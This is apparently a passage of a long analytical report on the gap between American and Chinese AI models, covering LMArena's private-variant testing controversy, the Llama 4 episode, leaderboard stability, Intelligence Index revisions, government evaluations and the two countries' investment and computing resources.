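| Nvidia | US | 2 | 13.3% |
| xAI | US | 1 | 22.0% |
| Anthropic | US | 0 | 16.2% |
| Alibaba | China | 1 | 15.3% |
| StepFun | China | 1 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek | China | 0 | 13.2% |
| Tencent | China | 0 | 10.4% |
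| Zhipu AI | China | 0 | 7.4% |

These counts are rough, partly because the makers of another 14 variants were not identified. The period also included the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when Meta had the most reason to test, so a different company might have ranked first in another quarter.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large companies tested more because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

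Developers may have tested different numbers of variants under the same rules, but permission to test many helps only those who know they have it. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and called the policy "unstated". LMArena replied that LMSYS had published rules on 1 March 2024 for evaluating unreleased models. But LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

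### How much does picking the best variant help?

A company that publishes only its best variant's score benefits from the winner's curse. If it submits ten identical copies of a model and each gets 3,000 votes, the copies' scores will have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 points, and the highest will be about 10 points too high on average.

In practice, the variants usually differ, because developers try different training data and settings. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking the best of ten then gains about 32 points over an average variant. Only about 3 of those points are luck, and the other 29 reflect voters' real preference for the chosen variant.

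| Variants tested | Gain if identical (all luck) | Gain if different | Luck in the gain if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

The table uses the average maximum of a set of scores that follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula that overestimates this maximum, so they get higher figures of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants and about 56 for 50 different ones. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

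Singh and colleagues also give a much larger estimate in a summary box, where testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text of the same section they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between the variants arbitrarily. This criticism is fair because outsiders don't know how much companies' real variants differ, and it applies equally to the 50 points and to the 20-point spread behind the table.

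The gain from luck fades because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. LMArena considers the rest of the gain legitimate, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that a company with a single submission doesn't get this help, so a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one. The chosen variant's score still accurately measures what voters prefer, but it becomes a worse guide to other abilities if the company picked that variant for its appeal to voters.

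Cohere also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from this kind of chance difference. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a 38-point difference that is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points.

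### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of a Llama 4 model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on Arena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model Meta was releasing to the public. When they tried the public version, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on Arena.

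Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog on language models, quoted LMArena's response. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, said it would add the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. Meta denied this, and Stanford HAI reports both claims without saying which is true. LMArena's statement confirms only that Meta had tuned the version on Arena to appeal to voters.

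The episode did not change the gap between the two countries' top models, because Google's model was already ahead of Meta's. But it shows that a company can earn a high Arena score with a model that most users will never get.

### Who gets the votes and prompts?

Developers also learn from the battles. A company that hosts its own model for Arena can see every prompt visitors send to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of the model's battles.

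Singh and colleagues estimated that closed models had received 61.4% of all the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Open-weight models got 29.7%, and models the researchers classed as fully open-source, because of their more permissive licences, got 8.9%. LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models at only 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about what counts as "open".

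Arena's figure may also measure something different. In another post, LMArena wrote that over 40% of battles "include an open model". Since each battle has two models, open models could have made up as little as 20% of all appearances.

LMArena defends the uneven shares by saying it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the site for visitors. New models also get extra battles. OpenAI's 34% peak, for example, was for GPT-4.5 on 28 February 2025, apparently a day after its release, and was based on a sample of only 100 battles. The daily peaks in the table above are therefore poor estimates of how often each company's models normally appeared.

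To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

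| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If these win rates came from votes on Arena, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points. LMArena objected that they came from ArenaHard, a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than by human voters. The first version had seen no Arena data, so some of the improvement may come from learning to handle open-ended requests in general. Large companies can train on plenty of conversations from their own chatbots, so they would probably gain much less from Arena data. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style prompts while its academic knowledge stays the same.

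Old prompts are useful for training partly because visitors repeat them. In 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts were duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. This repetition weakens the argument that a developer cannot prepare for Arena's questions, but most prompts were new, and Arena now limits how many votes it counts on the most repeated ones.

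### Removed models

Arena also decides which older models stay in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, including 80% of closed models and 88% to 89% of open ones. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

Removing a model can distort the ranking if people's questions change afterwards, because its old results still count but it is never tested on the new questions. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of questions halfway through and found that removing one model at that point changed the final order. They did not measure how much removals have shifted real Arena scores.

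The effect on the gap between two current models is probably small, since both have recent votes against many of the same opponents. It could matter more when comparing models released years apart.

### What has Arena changed?

Arena has since adopted several rules that make these practices more visible. LMArena updated its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to state that all developers may test multiple variants, and introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. In September 2025 it began a public log of changes to its methods (LMArena, 2025). Under the policy, LMArena also marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes have arrived. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had proposed such a label only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once, and only until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

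The policy of Arena (2026), last updated on 30 April, includes a rule that would have applied to a case like Llama 4. If a developer wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's full public release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. Arena also removes models that don't become publicly available within two weeks of the score's release.

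But companies can still publish only their best result. According to Arena's FAQ, a code-named model gets a public score only if it meets the company's own criteria for release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to limit how many each company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This keeps models that readers can't use out of the ranking, but it also prevents readers from seeing how many variants a company tested.

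The two sides discussed corrections to *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025. When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, it still argued in its abstract that choosing the best score biases the results.

### How few votes can change first place?

Even without private testing, very few votes may decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched older Arena data for the votes that most influenced the top position, removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model first.

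Such a small number of votes can change which model ranks first only when the top two are practically tied. Rankings on MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully prepared questions, were much harder to change.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi got similar results in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026). In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing five influential votes changed the leader, as did reversing three. On MT-bench, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Across their datasets, it took on average 13 times as many changes when the new order had to be clear of the confidence intervals. Changes to randomly chosen votes hardly affected the overall order.

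The 39-point gap of November 2026 is much more stable than those near-ties. About 240 of Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes would have to have turned out differently for its score to fall to Kimi K3's. Even then, Gemini 4 Argon would be ahead of Kimi K3.

These studies describe how sensitive a ranking is, whether or not anyone tries to change it. Coordinated voting is a separate problem. Fleisig and colleagues used public Arena data to show that rankings open to public voting are vulnerable to manipulation, and they proposed defences. Arena already tries to detect malicious users and bots, limits the number of votes from one internet address and discards votes that don't fit normal patterns.

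Singh and colleagues did not investigate coordinated voting, which would have required raw data that Arena doesn't publish. No one has published an estimate of how common coordinated voting is, or whether it has helped American or Chinese models more.

### Who pays Arena?

The companies that Arena ranks are also among its customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025. Sales reached an annual rate of $30 million within four months and $100 million after eight. Sacra infers from this growth that most of the early revenue came from a small number of leading AI developers and large enterprises.

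Arena charges customers according to how much they test, so it has a financial reason not to set the strict limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues recommend. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra warns that even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the public ranking.

Selling evaluations gives Arena a conflict of interest, but that isn't evidence that any company has bought a better score. The conflict also can't explain the uneven testing of early 2025, which happened before the sales began. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, but not the private tests.

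The ranked companies have a lot to gain from a high position. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using Arena scores to evaluate "billions of dollars of investment". Cohere also has a stake, since it competes with the companies its researchers criticised.

### Do these effects widen or narrow the gap between the countries?

No study has measured how private testing, access to data or the removal of models affects the gap between American and Chinese models. Singh and colleagues compared closed models with open ones, and large companies with small ones, but their lists of developers give some idea of the direction of the effect, at least for early 2025.

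Private testing probably widened the gap between American and Chinese models. The table lists 49 private variants from American companies and two from Chinese ones. The researchers identified none from DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 to 23 points of the best American model in February 2025. Choosing the best of several variants could account for some or all of a lead that size, though nobody knows whether the leading American models that month had benefited from it.

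Luck in private testing is too small to explain the gap of late 2026. If Google had picked Gemini 4 Carbon from ten equally good variants, about 8 of its 39 points over Kimi K3 would be due to luck. For Gemini 4 Argon, which has far more votes, luck would account for about 4 of the 32 points. The number of variants that Google or Moonshot AI tested is not public.

The pattern of early 2025 may also no longer hold. The researchers found no private variants from Anthropic, whose model led the ranking in March 2026, and Chinese companies may test many more variants now than they did then.

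Access to data probably favoured American companies too, though not all of them equally. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's most frequently shown models appeared in up to 15% and 13% of a day's battles, not far below Anthropic's 16%. Google and OpenAI were well ahead of all three. Any developer can also train on the votes and conversations that Arena publishes.

A disadvantage for open models does not always put China at a disadvantage. It would have widened the US-China gap in February 2025, when the best Chinese model was open-weight and the best American one was closed. But Meta, the company with the most private variants, also released open-weight models. By March 2026 the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, was closed and 10 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.

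If Chinese companies tuned their models to please voters more than American companies did, that could narrow the gap in top scores and make it understate the American lead in other kinds of work. But the clearest known case of such tuning is Llama 4, an American model, and Chinese models did not generally lose points on Arena's expert prompts, where an appealing style should help less. Both facts are weak evidence about whichever model is China's best at a given time.

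Arena could measure much of this from its own records. For each company, it would need to publish the number of variants tested before a release, those variants' scores at the time, and the chosen model's score based only on new votes.

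## Do other measures show the same gap?

In late 2026, the American lead was clearer on most other measures than on Arena's text leaderboard. The best American model led by 70 points on Arena's ranking for front-end development, compared with 39 on the text leaderboard. On an index that combines nine harder tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. In July, however, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come first or close to first on some of the same measures, and Axios reported that the American lead was gone.

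### Arena's front-end and agent leaderboards

Arena has a separate ranking for front-end development, which means building the part of a website or app that people see and click on. IT之家 covers this ranking in its weekly articles. Kimi K3 entered that ranking in first place in the week of 13–19 July 2026. In the same week, it was ninth on Arena's text ranking and tenth on its general coding ranking, where it was 24 points behind the best Claude model.

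By the week ending 2 August, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 had overtaken K3 in front-end development, by 1,705 points to 1,676. Chinese companies still had four of the top eight models in IT之家's table. K3 was 46 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, which led the text leaderboard at the time.

In late November, only one Chinese model was in the front-end top ten. IT之家 lists Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ninth with 1,752 ±16 points, 70 behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,822 ±15. At that gap, Fable 5.2 should win about 60% of head-to-head votes against Qwen4 Max. Kimi K3 had dropped to 23rd.

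Most of this lead comes from Anthropic, which had the top three models. Qwen4 Max was 17 points behind Google's best model and 12 behind OpenAI's, both within the margins of error.

Arena's agent leaderboard covers models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It ranks them by "net improvement", which is a percentage rather than a rating. IT之家 lists three other signals beside it: the rate of confirmed task success, the ratio of praise to complaints, and how controllable the model was. "Improvement" implies a baseline, which IT之家 doesn't name, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of tasks that a model completed. It also isn't a plain average of the other three signals, since that average would be 38.6% for Fable 5.2, whose net improvement is 27.4%.

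Qwen4 Max was again the best Chinese model, in 18th place with 7.3%. Fable 5.2's margin of error is 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain its 20-point lead over Qwen4 Max. The pattern was similar for confirmed task success, with 22.9% for Fable 5.2 and 8.9% for Qwen4 Max. Fable 5.2 is also well ahead of other American models, but the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, still had 19.1%.

### Did Kimi K3 erase the American lead?

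Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights, as promised. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as the company's previous models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". The article's main evidence was K3's front-end result and its position on the text leaderboard, where it had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at a 40% lower price.

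Other figures from that month also looked good for China. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the performance gap at a record-low 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. K3 had not yet come out, and the report credited Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 for the narrowing. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) then placed K3 third on the firm's Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59).

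Even in July, "erased" was too strong a word, because K3 was behind the best American models on both the text leaderboard and the index. By the start of August, it had also lost first place in front-end development. K3 cost $0.94 per index task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 at $1.80 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04 and scored two points higher than K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its predecessor, K2.6.

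The narrower claim about Opus 4.8 was still true in late November, when K3 led that model on the text leaderboard by 1,488 points to 1,482, though Anthropic had released several newer models by then. Axios had also warned that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 could restore some of the American lead, and Opus 5 did so in front-end development within weeks.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, meaning that it had trained K3 on that model's answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Fable 5 entered the Intelligence Index only five weeks before K3, which left little time for it to be the main source of K3's abilities.

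### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Version 5 has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the tests have a fixed standard for success, such as requiring a program to pass every check, so a pleasant style helps much less than it does on Arena.

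In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12th with 47. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) contrasts this with the previous year, when Chinese models were catching up fast.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows the model in fourth place in October with 55 points on version 4.3.2 of the index, 3 points behind the leader. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, and K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By early December Fable 5.2 had raised the top score by 7 points, while K3.1 Pro had gained 1.

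The gap widened by 15 points in about six weeks. About nine of those points came from changing the tests and about six from newer American models.

This wasn't the first time a revision had widened the gap. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. One way to separate the two is to follow the same models from one version to the next:

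| Models | Before the revision | Gap | After the revision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60 and 54 (v4.0) | 6 | 55 and 43 (v4.1) | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 60 and 57 (v4.1) | 3 | 50 and 44 (v4.3) | 6 |
| Leading model and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58 and 55 (v4.3) | 3 | 58 and 46 (v5.0) | 12 |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis (April 2026 and June 2026). In the second row, Fable 5's later score comes from a September post archived by The Code. K3's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, which uses a minor update of the same version. The 58 before the October revision is K3.1 Pro's score plus the 3-point gap.

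Each time, the Chinese model lost more points than the American one. New Chinese models then narrowed the gap again. On version 4.1, for example, GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Fable 5 in June, and K3 was 3 points behind a month later.

The results Artificial Analysis published in October show which tests Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored differently on. The last column is the difference between their scores multiplied by the test's weight in the index.

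| Test | Task | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Share of the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that a project would accept | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

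These four tests make up half of the index and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis had added or replaced all four in the October revision. On the other half, the two models scored nearly the same, and K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks carried out by typing commands.

A gap that appears when the tests change can still be real. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, considers the revision reasonable because complex coding, long autonomous work and scientific problems matter more than factual questions. But the choice of tests and weights is a judgement, and the gap would be smaller if Terminal-Bench 4.0 had more weight.

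The index could put Chinese models at a disadvantage in two ways. Its tests are mainly in English, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology page. And models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis spreads the judging across the three companies' models to reduce favouritism, but none of the judges is Chinese. Still, Kimi K3 came second on an earlier version of AA-Briefcase in July, with 1,547 points to Fable 5's 1,583.

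The gap is much larger for anyone who wants to run a Chinese model on their own computers. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights when version 5 came out. The best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which each scored 32 points, 26 behind the leader. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

### Government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has been testing the leading Chinese models since 2025. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from five fields, and CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the most capable models of the time.

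CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older than GLM-5.2.

CAISI (2026) charts overall capability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. On Arena, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of beating the other model in a vote.

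In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models. One of the tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn software flaws into working attacks. K3 failed at the hardest levels but did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In another test, K3 completed a 32-step attack in a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported.

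CAISI has an interest in the outcome. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it said its mandate included both assessing Chinese models and advancing American leadership in AI. That could influence which models and tasks it selects and which results it emphasises. But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

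### How many months behind?

CAISI's estimates of four to eight months are close to those of Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that American companies have made every model at the frontier of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

A lag in months depends heavily on how it is calculated. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, a gap of 8 points on its index. It also estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months.

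The gap in points and the lag in months can change by different amounts because the frontier moves in jumps. If an American company releases a much better model tomorrow, the gap in points grows at once, but the lag in months grows by only a day. The lag is also harder to measure, since a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure it: count from the frontier model with the next higher score, count from the one with the next lower score, or, as scaling01 prefers, compare smooth lines drawn through each country's results.

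In July, for example, Kimi K3 scored 57 points on the Intelligence Index. The next frontier model below it was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points, and the next above was Fable 5, with 60. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 seven weeks before K3, and Fable 5 had joined the index five weeks before K3. So K3 was five to seven weeks behind on the index, but about eight months behind on the text leaderboard.

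### Why the measures disagree

The table brings the main results together. For CAISI and Epoch AI, the gap is the time by which Chinese models trail.

| Measure | Date | US model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Late November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 | Kimi K3: 1,488 | 39 points |
| Arena, front-end | Late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 1,822 | Qwen4 Max: 1,752 | 70 points |
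| Arena, agents | Late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 27.4% | Qwen4 Max: 7.3% | 20 percentage points |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 points |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.2 | Early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | not given | not given | 6% |
| CAISI, overall | April 2026 | frontier trend | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
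| CAISI, overall | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | various | various | 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes only from the units. An Arena point is a small step in the odds of winning a vote, while a point on the Intelligence Index is one hundredth of the whole scale. Percentages make the confusion worse. Dividing the early December index gap by the lower score, as Stanford HAI does with Arena's gap, gives 38%, while the same calculation for the text leaderboard gives 2.6%. The 38% depends on how hard the index's tests are, and the 2.6% depends on the arbitrary level of Arena's scale.

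The size of the American lead in late 2026 depended on the task. It was modest in conversation, larger in front-end development, and very clear in agent work, science and hard academic questions. Chinese models did not always do worse on technical work, however. K3.1 Pro's best result was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and in July K3 did better in front-end development than in conversation. Easy questions also bring scores on the text leaderboard closer together, so part of the difference between it and the harder tests would exist even if the models had the same strengths and weaknesses.

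Test secrecy is another possible explanation, since developers can train a model for a test whose questions are public. Artificial Analysis wrote in the September post that it has been adding private tests partly "to prevent gaming". It raised the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers from 40% to 45% that month and to 60% in October. Such a change would lower the score of a model that had relied on familiar questions.

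But secrecy probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro. Nearly 7 of the 12 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are not among the hidden tests that make up the 60%. The hidden tests are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Developers had time to prepare for HLE-Diamond because its questions were selected from an older exam. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so a lack of time to prepare could have mattered there. K3 also placed second on AA-Briefcase in July, which shows that a Chinese model could do well on a private test.

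These rankings usually compare models at their highest settings, which cost more to run, and a different setting can reverse the order of the two countries' models. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04 per task, but only 35 at low effort, for $0.98. The low-effort score is 11 points below K3.1 Pro's.

On the previous version of the index, K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task. In *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, 송 (2026) calculated that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, but added that K3.1 Pro was slower and gave longer answers. A buyer with a limited budget could also choose GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on version 5, nine points more than K3.1 Pro, for $1.27 per task.

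Some people choose a Chinese model for other reasons. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an August article on Zhipu's models, reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and easy to use. Some ran it on their own computers, where it was faster than on the public services.

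## What can one model's score say about a country?

A high Arena score shows that at least one company in a country can offer a chatbot that people like. People who conclude from the 39-point gap of March 2026 that China has nearly caught up in AI also assume that the top model is typical of the country's developers and that no one is keeping a better one private. They assume, too, that the country has the money and chips to run such models on a large scale, and that its companies could have built them without learning from foreign ones.

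### One company's model

Each country's top score belongs to a single model, so removing one company can change the gap between the countries even if every other laboratory stays the same. Without Anthropic, the best American model in March would have been xAI's, and the gap would have shrunk by 8 points to 31. Without ByteDance, the best Chinese model would have been Zhipu's GLM-5, and the gap would have grown by 10 points to 49.

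A top score also doesn't show how many strong developers a country has. Four American companies had a model that scored higher than ByteDance's that month. ByteDance also wasn't China's most productive developer. Stanford HAI counts three notable models from ByteDance in 2025 and 11 from Alibaba, whose best Arena score in March was 15 points lower than ByteDance's.

A model's nationality depends partly on convention. When Stanford HAI counts notable models, it assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. The hardware is also international, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

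### Models that never reach the leaderboard

Arena publishes scores only for models that people can use, which excludes some of the strongest American models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the general public has no access to Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. In May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) said Mythos could find software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and warned that such a model could widen the difference between countries "overnight". Some people in China were calling it a "reverse DeepSeek". The gap between the top US and Chinese models on Arena that month was only 29 points.

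Unreleased models also produced some of the year's most important research. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, the kind of problem used in encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the attack. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its unreleased models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

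Adding these models to the text leaderboard might barely change the gap, because Claude Fable 5.2 scores about the same there as Opus 4.6 despite being much better at technical work. But they matter to a country's position, partly because a laboratory can use its best model to build the next one. 祁 reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is probably the main reason, though the estimate is uncertain.

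Much less is known about unreleased Chinese models. JPMorganChase points out that the governments and companies of both countries have little incentive to disclose progress or problems, so outsiders often learn where a country stands only when a model like DeepSeek-R1 appears. A Chinese company could have an unannounced model stronger than Kimi K3.

The limited evidence available doesn't suggest a large hidden lead. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, so it wasn't holding back its best work then. According to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military researchers using the outputs of American models to train smaller, specialised systems. Another Reuters report, carried by BusinessWorld, described a dozen tenders from the Chinese armed forces that indicated the use of DeepSeek models. The armed forces would have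 less reason to ask for those models if they had a much better general model of their own.

### Money and computing power

The two countries are much further apart in resources than in Arena scores. Most of the figures below come from the AI Index. The computing shares are from an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. The last row is from a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the NeurIPS conference, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

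| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of the world's high-end AI computing power | about 74% | about 14% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in AI, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Where NeurIPS authors worked, 2025 sample | 34% | 41% |

The investment figures differ by a factor of 23, but they leave out Chinese state money. According to a footnote in the AI Index, highlighted in Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), Chinese government-guided funds deployed about $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including an estimated $184 billion for AI. Spread evenly, the AI money comes to less than $8 billion a year, though the later years probably got more. Even if China had spent the entire $184 billion in 2025, on top of its private investment, the total would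 still be below American private investment that year.

The spending plans of large companies also show a US lead. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

An Arena score doesn't reflect how many people a company can serve with its model. Computing power determines how many people and automated agents can use a model at once, and how many experiments its developer can run. Chan reports that Chinese start-ups in particular are short of computing power because of American export controls on advanced chips and a relative lack of capital.

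The count of notable models is a weaker comparison. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances, historical significance and citations. It keeps adding older models to its list, so totals from different editions of the AI Index don't form a trend. Fudan University gives American and Chinese totals of 61 and 15 for 2023 and 40 and 15 for 2024. Stanford HAI says that releases fell in every major region in 2025, even though the 2025 figures for both countries are higher than those 2024 totals.

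These differences in resources make the small gap in scores more impressive if Chinese companies narrowed it through efficiency. The differences are also a reason to ask whether the companies had help.

### Cost and adoption

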